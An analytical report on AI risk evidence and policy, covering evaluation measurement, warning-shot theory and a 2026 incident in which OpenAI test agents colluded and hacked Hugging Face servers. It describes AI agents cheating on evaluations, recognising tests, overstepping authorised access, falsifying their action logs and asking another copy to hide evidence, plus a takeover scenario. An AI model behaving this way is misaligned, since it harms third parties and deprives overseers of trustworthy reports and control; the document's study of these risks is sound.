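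Critics can still test parts of the claim through ordinary scientific argument, without anyone publishing anything dangerous. Nielsen suggests first asking whether the laws of physics allow a recipe for ruin at all, and only then whether an AI could find it. One example is the ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, which turns all the water it touches into more of itself and freezes the oceans. A common rebuttal is that water molecules in the sea have fallen into so many arrangements by chance that such ice would already have formed if it could. Nielsen accepts that this makes the ice very unlikely to form by accident, but replies that even a fairly simple arrangement might never have come up by chance, and someone could still design it.

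Nielsen thinks people disagree so strongly about superintelligence mainly because they differ in how far they trust simple models and rough analogies. He compares this to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and scientists reached their present consensus in the 1980s and 1990s. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the climate question took most of a century to settle and a superintelligence, unlike atmospheric gases, could outthink the people studying it.

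### Harms that customers do not notice

Companies fix some dangers without waiting for anyone to prove them, because they would otherwise lose customers. Nielsen calls this "market-supplied safety". It works only when the harm is quick and easy to see and falls on the customers themselves, which is why markets do badly with air pollution.

In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and it soon learned from users to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. The embarrassment gave other companies a reason to develop better training methods. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer.

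Aviation is Nielsen's best example. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he could make any. The man said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which is very slightly safer, but that airlines won't because passengers hate it.

The market deserves only some of the credit, because public investigators work out why aircraft crash and regulators can ground them. People can still get the cause wrong. The Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and three of them broke up in mid-air within a few years. Nielsen blamed the square windows, as many people do, until a reader told him that this was a myth based on a misreading of the accident report.

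He expects markets to do much worse with superintelligence. Many of the harms will stay hidden inside the models for a long time. Others will come from the progress of the whole industry, so nobody can blame any one company. The same abilities will often produce both the benefits and the harms. A company whose model designs a new drug will take the credit, but it is unlikely to accept any responsibility if a stranger later uses another firm's model, built with the same know-how, to design something harmful.

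Fire poses a similar problem. Nobody tries to make a match that can't burn down a house. As of 2014, the United States was instead spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including better materials, building rules and systems for detecting and fighting fires. Much of this protects the neighbours as well as the buyer, so people would buy too little on their own. Nielsen admits that nobody has a comparable programme for superintelligence.

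Markets will still fix many problems. A company whose AI agent deletes customers' files will fix the agent quickly or lose those customers. Nielsen worries that such fixes, by making the product more dependable, will attract more users and investors. For example, RLHF made chatbots polite enough for the public, which helped make ChatGPT a success and start the current AI race.

### Does solving visible problems bring the danger closer?

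Wei Dai made a more general version of this argument in November 2025. It goes roughly like this:

1. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while they can see that it has an unsolved safety problem.
2. They may well go ahead if the remaining problems are ones they cannot see or do not understand.
3. Solving a visible problem therefore removes a reason to wait, and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones.
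4. So for anyone mainly worried about human extinction, work on highly visible problems has little value and may even do harm. Making hidden problems visible is much more useful, and almost as good as solving them.

Suppose leaders will deploy an AI system once the problems they can see are solved. If researchers will solve those problems by 2030 and a hidden one by 2033, leaders will deploy the system three years too early. Extra funding that solves the visible problems by 2028 would make that five years. If someone makes the hidden problem obvious to the leaders, they will wait until 2033.

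Many of the replies disputed the first premise. One commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Others thought that competition would push companies to deploy a system even if they knew it had a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. If so, solving a visible problem makes the system safer but hardly changes when it is deployed.

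Some evidence for this has since appeared. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for all the leading laboratories to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, his company's models were by then improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. His call for a joint slowdown is what one would expect from someone who sees a danger and does not want to stop alone.

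Another reply is that researchers may need to work on visible problems before they can solve the hidden ones. Dai attributes this view to Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, who thought researchers needed to practise on today's models before they could make far more capable ones do what people intend. In response, Dai would ask whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

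The harm done by work on visible problems depends on how much it speeds up deployment. If solving a visible problem two years sooner brings deployment forward by two years, Dai has a strong case. If it brings deployment forward by a month, researchers lose a month of work on hidden problems, but the deployed system has one fewer fault, which seems worthwhile. Nobody has measured this effect, and it probably varies between companies.

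Dai later listed some of the problems he has tried to make people see, in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*. Several concern human weakness more than faulty machines. AI might give people so much power that it corrupts their values, for example, or it might manipulate them, perhaps without anyone intending it to. Others concern strategy:

- A short pause in AI development may achieve surprisingly little compared with a long one.
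- A developer that takes safety seriously may struggle to win a race against one that doesn't.
- Attackers may gain more from AI than defenders do.
- After the arrival of human-level AI, better coordination may favour ever larger organisations and concentrate wealth and power.

Some problems on the list are stranger, such as the possibility of influencing universes vastly larger than our own. One commenter suggested that if people have tried for years to explain how a problem would lead to catastrophe and still can't, it may not be that dangerous. That is a fair test, although some of the problems have had very little attention.

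Dai doubts that anyone can make the relevant people understand all of these problems. He suggests that it might work better to convince leaders that there are probably important problems they cannot see. A leader who accepted this would have a good reason to be careful, but no way to tell when it was safe to proceed. Dai also hopes that future AI advisers will explain the problems, but many of the problems are philosophical, and he doubts that AI will be good enough at philosophy.

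### What a time horizon measures

Even when everyone agrees on what to look for, it can be hard to measure. One of the best-known measures of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how many hours the task would take a human expert.

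METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks as quickly as they can, and averages their times. The tasks mainly involve software, machine learning and computer security. A model then attempts each task, normally six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has a two-in-three chance of completing a one-hour task and a one-in-three chance of completing a four-hour task.

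The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, though people often take it to mean how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do everything a professional does in two hours, because the tasks are unusually tidy and the people METR times come to them with little background, like a new employee in the first week.

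### Three scores for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, and got three very different answers:

| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

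At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work and 11,400 hours is more than five years. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the difference to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you are in boots.

METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

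METR considered none of the three figures robust, because each scoring method has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure gives no credit to a model that could have done the work honestly. If cheating counts as success, the score mixes programming skill with skill at finding the answer key. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The amount of cheating may also depend on how testers word their instructions.

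METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores from OpenAI. This judgement was sensible, but it meant that an outside check on OpenAI relied partly on OpenAI's own numbers. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

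### When the test is too easy

Testers need tasks that a model fails to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In February, METR (2026) reported that the best models had nearly exhausted its expanded set of tasks, and it now calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Another group had the same problem in September 2026 when it tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could answer without first writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* could only place the figure between 8 minutes and an hour.

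Time horizons are also harder to compare than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Readers who judge progress directly from a chart of time horizons will overrate some gains and underrate others.

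METR released new results in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and more tasks that require judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which weakens Dai's hope of AI advisers.

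Some critics think that tests of this kind make AI look better than it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that testers favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them, while real work is messier. He cites OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. In that data, the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. METR accepts part of this criticism, having found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. But a test can exaggerate how useful a model is in an office and still be too easy to show the most it can do.

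### Models that recognise a test

Finding out what a model will do when nobody is checking is harder than finding out what it can do, because a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

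Suppose 20 of 100 models would overstep their limits half the time in real use. If they can't recognise a test, ten trials of each model will catch nearly all of them, since the chance that such a model behaves well ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000. But if they always recognise the test and behave well during it, all 100 models will pass however many times it is repeated, and 20 of them will still be dangerous.

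METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

After its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra may be much better behaved, or it may have recognised the test, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

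METR thinks that an ordinary test before release can never settle how far AI is speeding up a company's own research, and that outsiders need deep access to the company's internal systems. It got much more access at Anthropic, where it spent eleven weeks studying the question. Its report of 5 November 2026 concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. This surprised some specialists. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

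But readers cannot check the conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that this evidence might help other developers move faster. The problem Nielsen raises about dangerous details therefore applies to ordinary company data as well as to recipes for weapons. The public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like, and even METR's researchers, who saw the evidence, are unsure how to interpret it.

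## Can a warning event supply the missing evidence?

An accident might settle how dangerous AI is if arguments and tests cannot. A warning event is a harm or near miss, short of the feared catastrophe, that could change what people believe and lead them to act. Many people call it a warning shot, and some who worry about AI have long expected one to convince people whom their arguments had not. A strong candidate occurred in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company's computers without being told to.

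### Policy windows

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed an explanation for why governments act on some problems and ignore others. He built on a 1972 theory of organisations in which, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems, solutions and decision-makers exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon saw three separate "streams" in politics: the conditions that people recognise as problems, the proposals for dealing with them, and the political forces that make leaders willing and able to act. Major change becomes possible when all three come together, in what he called a window of opportunity.

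Somebody often has to work out a solution before policymakers care about the problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention tends to move to another subject before there is time to develop a solution from scratch, and that most windows of opportunity close unused. The ozone hole was discovered at a good moment, because the Vienna Convention had just given diplomats a forum in which to propose cuts in CFCs.

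An accident can draw attention to a problem, but passing a law also takes a draft bill and a legislature that supports it. People also have to decide what kind of problem it is. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) describes Kingdon's framework as a tool for situations that people can interpret in more than one way. People could describe a break-in by AI agents as a failure of computer security, corporate negligence or an early loss of control over AI, and each description suggests a different law.

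### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, doubts that people will ever agree that powerful AI is close. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but when students sat in groups of three, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. If the three had decided independently, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups.

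Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look foolish. Each student tries to seem calm while checking the others' reactions, and sees two calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows the others heard it too, so they can leave without embarrassment.

He expects AI to produce many warning signs but none that serves as an alarm, because people can always explain an advance away. For example, when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that AI was improving and partly that chess was easier than they had thought. Experts may not see the breakthrough coming either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced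 one.

Forecasters have had similar trouble with AI. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* notes that between 2021 and 2023, the date for "truly general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2049 to 2033. It argues that people may not know the date until it is too late, so they must be willing to act without knowing it.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. On this view, a group could create an alarm by choosing a signal and practising the response. Astronomers did roughly this when they chose a 1% chance of impact as their signal, though the number has no special meaning in physics. It would be harder with AI, since even METR could not settle on a single score for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it does not look impossible.

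Yudkowsky was also writing about the arrival of general AI. It is easier to agree on whether a harmful event happened, such as a company's agents breaking into someone else's servers, although people can still argue about what it means.

### Eight conditions

In 2026, writers who believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's understanding would kill everyone set out what a warning event would need in order to work. They support an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, much like MIRI, whose stated aim is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Their eight conditions are roughly these:

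- The event is likely enough that it may actually happen.
- It comes in time for people to prevent the catastrophe.
- It is visceral, so that people notice it and remember it.
- It is sudden enough for a society to experience it as a single moment.
- It is unexpected, and therefore makes people reconsider what they believed.
- People attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was really responsible.
- It causes a backlash against further AI development, and does not make people want more AI.
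- Somebody has a credible response ready and is in a position to promote it.

They then applied all but the last condition, which depends little on the type of event, to several imagined disasters.

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be sudden and horrifying, but they doubt that anyone could prove AI's part in it. Scientists are still not certain where COVID-19 came from, and a germ designed with AI might look just like a natural one. The company that ran the AI might find incriminating conversations in its records, but only if it had kept them and the culprit had not spread the work across several accounts, and even then it might prefer to say nothing. Governments would meanwhile be using AI to fight the disease, which would make AI look more like a solution. Even a disaster on this scale may change little. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and they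 think governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic.

Armed forces adopt AI in small steps and tend to like the results. The United States began developing the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help find targets, in 2017, and an estimated 80,000 of its personnel now use it. In April 2026 Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned machines, but coverage of such assaults has mostly been limited to the defence press. Armed robots facing a crowd in a rich democracy would shock far more people, but the crowd might blame the police or the manufacturer. In war, a public that sees robots destroyed instead of soldiers killed will probably ask for more of them.

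Attacks on infrastructure are somewhat better warnings. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside computer security remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company then shut down its own pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol. This attack did no physical damage but made a much deeper impression because it interrupted ordinary life. Investigators could probably detect AI's part in a future attack of this kind. However, people already expect cyberattacks, each one makes the next less surprising, and the obvious response is to buy AI for defence. If a hostile country was behind the attack, most of the anger would be directed at that country.

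The writers conclude that a warning event that produces an adequate response may well never come, and that nobody should wait for one. This conclusion depends partly on what they count as adequate. Someone who wants AI companies to be more careful, but does not want a halt, could regard a surge in cyber defence spending as a success.

A long list of conditions can also make failure seem more certain than it is. If each of eight conditions independently holds 80% of the time, a single event meets all eight only 17% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten events does is 84%. The real conditions are not independent, because horrifying events tend to cause a backlash and repeated events surprise people less. A warning also doesn't need to meet all eight. The ozone hole helped bring about a treaty although nobody had seen it hurt anyone and scientists still disagreed about its cause.

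### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran large numbers of agents, AI systems that carry out a task by acting on a computer, and each was supposed to work alone without internet access. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents went on to discuss with one another.

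Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were not supposed to communicate with each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in less than a week. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Some agents refused to take part, describing the attack as unethical.

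Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. People who heard about the attack in July generally assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test, but the agents could already work those out. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. It made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, they had succeeded on a small scale.

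OpenAI had earlier warnings of its own. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, as well as agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July the security team repaired the affected system, which happened to erase the message board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had built another. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. Warnings had appeared for nearly two months, but the people who noticed them were not the ones who could have understood what they meant.

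In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, escaping from tests or faking results.

### What did it prove?

The attack supplied evidence that no argument could. Some AI agents have now escaped a test, cooperated without permission and deceived the people checking their work, so nobody can dismiss these risks as science fiction. By the end of August, a minister could point to a mechanism, a source and evidence that outsiders had checked.

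The outside check was limited. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied only the period from 7 to 13 July. They had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say they marked any removals that were important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their drafting decisions were affected by a worry that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

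The attack's implications for catastrophe are much harder to judge. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find something much smaller. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, frontier agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She thinks they could then corrupt the company's later models and gradually take control of the company.

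Nobody has a way to measure half a takeover, and someone less worried could point out that these agents were trying to pass a test, not seize power. But it is hard to dismiss Cotra's more specific observation that the agents put little effort into hiding from people because they were concentrating on the scorer. If a later group concentrates on people instead, there may be no clear warning.

The evidence about remedies is also mixed. OpenAI calculated that the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but it had not switched that monitoring on for these tests. That suggests an easy fix, although the same monitoring might not catch agents that are more careful than those in July. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models during training for using forbidden methods, which may have taught them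 to behave this way. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

### How the attack measures up

The grades below are this report's own and apply the eight conditions to the attack on Hugging Face.

| Condition | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The attack took place | Met |
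| Timely | OpenAI could still stop its agents | Probably met |
| Visceral | The known damage was to computers and data | Mostly unmet |
| Sudden | The attack lasted days, but similar incidents had been building up | Partly met |
| Unexpected | The scale surprised a specialist, but agents had escaped from tests before | Partly met |
| Attributed to AI | OpenAI said its own models were responsible | Met |
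| Backlash | Investigations and calls to slow down, along with calls for more AI in defence | Partly met |
| Available response | Congress had bills in preparation, but they fitted the attack poorly | Partly met |

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which is unusual for a company describing its own failure, but the warning was still open to dispute. Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the announcement was publicity first and an admission second. Such suspicion is reasonable when a company profits from appearing to have a very powerful product. The later report by outside investigators should have weakened that suspicion, but it came out five weeks after the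 headlines.

The victim's reaction, which included a request for more AI, shows why the backlash is hard to assess. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to publish the details of the hack. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, a reasonable request from someone whose company has just been hacked.

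### What the companies did

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards models for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company had delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI now requires the kind of monitoring that was missing in July. If a severe alert reaches the responders, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

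OpenAI made these sacrifices without a legal order. But it had another reason besides the attack, since it says it was separately strengthening its safeguards because of what Astra could do. The delay was also short enough that outside researchers were testing Astra in September.

After the incidents, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for a coordinated slowdown (*US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences*, 2026). In September all three, along with the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed an accord with President Donald Trump. According to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, but leaves room for later regulation. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and resisted anything that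 might hold the industry back.

The accord did not provide anyone to coordinate a slowdown. Its request that companies have their safety checked is useful, but a company can pass a safety audit without slowing down.

### What governments did

The first bill came two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill would let the government restrict or shut down risky AI models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

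The AI kill switch bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident counts only if it happens outside "structured testing", and that the bill applies to systems a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test, and the model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI had never released. Congress could fix this by changing a few lines, but it shows the danger of rushing to legislate after a warning event. The sponsors had a draft two days after the disclosure, five weeks before OpenAI and METR published what had happened.

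Investigators moved more slowly. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) shows that concern in the Senate was also bipartisan by September.

The law on what OpenAI's agents did is unclear. Hutchins noted that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack anyone. Making developers pay for the damage regardless of intent would be one way to avoid this difficulty. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported on 1 October that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wants AI developers to face the kind of liability that applies to makers of other products.

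Some senators treated the problem mainly as one of defence. In November Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton, the chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, asking for faster work on defensive AI tools and for security standards for AI agents. In the days before their letter, computer failures halted air travel in the United States and disrupted some services at JPMorgan Chase. The country's top homeland security official blamed ageing systems, not cyberattacks. After July, people may become quicker to suspect AI whenever a computer fails, and such false alarms could make a real warning less convincing.

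### What was already under way

Some of the activity in Congress would probably have happened even without the attack. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on the oversight of frontier AI, grew out of a draft from June, a month before the attack. In April, Lieu and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who later co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, had introduced a package of more than 20 earlier AI proposals.

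Another Senate effort apparently had more to do with a researcher's resignation than with the attack. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill largely because the researcher had left Anthropic over fears that AI was getting out of control. The attack may have made senators more willing to listen to him, but the two effects are hard to separate because both events happened within a few months.

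The attack's clearest effects were the Kill Switch Act, the questions from state and federal officials, and at least part of OpenAI's pause. It also brought outside investigators into a company to examine a live incident, which Wijk and colleagues hope will set a precedent.

### The election

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll asked about both together, so it doesn't show how many voters were thinking of rogue agents rather than their electricity bills.

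Other results suggest that electricity bills mattered a great deal. Voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the energy costs of data centres, but the Kill Switch Act was still in committee at the end of November. Restricting data centres might slow AI development a little by making computing power scarcer, but a rule about who pays for power lines would not have stopped agents from attacking Hugging Face.

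Attention also moved on, as Kingdon's theory predicts. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted the head of the chipmaker Nvidia set off a bipartisan push for stricter controls on chip exports. Congress had been debating such controls for years and could attach them to a defence bill due by the end of the year. Supporters of export controls therefore had a new scandal, a finished proposal and a deadline, while supporters of AI safety laws were still negotiating what those laws should contain.

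The new Congress may bring the streams closer together, but the president will still be in office and able to veto its bills. The Democrats have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They also have not settled how to organise their work on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work away from their own committees.

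### Gradual progress or the wrong response?

An optimist can say that warnings work, but slowly. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments struggle to act on forecasts but respond much more easily to failures that have already happened. A warning event therefore makes it possible to discuss measures that looked hopeless before, such as pauses and mandatory oversight. The months after July fit this fairly well. Heads of rival companies asked for a slowdown, a president who dislikes regulation signed an accord, and members of both parties wrote bills. The response to CFCs also came in stages, beginning with aerosol cans, and industrial countries did not complete their phase-out until 1996, about 22 years after the first warning.

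A pessimist can look at the same months and see a voluntary accord, a bill that does not cover the attack, and a vote about electricity. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, on the same forum, argues that people can take a near miss as reassurance. Early attempts by AI to do harm will look clumsy, almost by definition, and nothing terrible will follow. Some people think the Cold War's many near misses prove that the danger of nuclear war was never serious, because the war never came. The attack on Hugging Face could be misread in the same way, since the agents went to enormous trouble to fool a check that did not exist.

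The optimist is right that the attack changed what people in power were willing to say and, at OpenAI, what they did, but the pessimist better explains the laws so far. Companies acted within weeks on matters they controlled, while the strongest measures still depend on a Congress that takes office in January. This is roughly what Kingdon's theory predicts, and it would not be alarming if there were plenty of time.

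The time available matters more than which reading is correct. The Kill Switch Act gives officials 90 days to write the main rules. If the new Congress passed it by the end of January 2027 and the president signed it at once, those rules would be due around the end of April, more than nine months after the attack. Cotra's six months end at the end of February. She may be wrong by years, and agents able to hide inside a company might not try. But if she is roughly right, the rules would come after the danger they were meant to prevent had become possible, even if the law passed unusually fast.

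## When is early action better than waiting?

A government that waits for a warning event may respond too late, but one that acts earlier may spend money and restrict a useful technology to prevent a harm that would never have happened. A simple model shows what the choice depends on.

### Acting early or never acting

Four quantities matter at first:

- *p* is the chance that the threat is real.
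- *L* is the loss if it is real and nobody does anything.
- *C* is the cost of acting early, including any benefits of the technology that people give up.
- *e* is the share of the loss that early action prevents.

A government that never acts expects to lose pL. One that acts early pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. Early action is therefore better than never acting when

p > C / (eL)

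Suppose a threat has a 10% chance of being real and would then cause a loss of 1,000, perhaps in billions of dollars. Early action costs 20 and prevents half the loss. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for AI. Never acting costs 100 on average. Early action costs 70 on average, which is 20 for the measure plus 50 for the loss it fails to prevent. Early action is better than never acting if the chance is above 4%, which is the cost of 20 divided by the 500 it would save. So early action can be worthwhile even when the threat is probably not real.

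The less legible a threat is, the harder these numbers are to estimate, and *e* may be the hardest. Officials can't say how much of a loss they would prevent unless they know roughly how the harm would happen and have a remedy in mind. If the best known measure would prevent only 1% of the loss, it saves at most 10 and costs 20, so it isn't worth taking even if the threat is certain. People who argue about whether a recipe for ruin is likely enough to justify action often overlook how much of the loss that action would prevent.

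### Waiting for evidence

Officials who put off a decision usually mean to act once they know more. Their plan adds three more quantities:

- *q* is the chance that, if the threat is real, convincing evidence arrives in time.
- *C2* is the cost of acting late.
- *e2* is the share of the loss that late action prevents.

"In time" means early enough that starting work on a response would still be useful. The evidence must also lead someone to act, so *q* was much lower for asbestos than you would expect from the state of the science.

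Waiting costs nothing if the threat turns out not to be real, which is its great attraction. If the threat is real and the evidence comes in time, the government pays C2 and prevents part of the loss. If the evidence comes too late, the government suffers the whole loss. The expected cost of waiting is

p[q·C2 + (1 − q·e2)L]

Suppose late action costs 40, twice as much as early action, because the government has to hurry. It prevents 80% of the loss, because by then officials know what they are dealing with. The average costs are:

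| Policy | q = 0.5 | q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 100 | 100 |
| Act early | 70 | 70 |
| Wait for evidence | 62 | 77.2 |
| Spend 3 to raise q by 0.3, then wait | 42.2 | 57.4 |

Waiting is better than acting early if the evidence has a 50% chance of arriving in time, but worse if the chance is 30%. The two policies are equally good when this chance, *q*, is about 39%.

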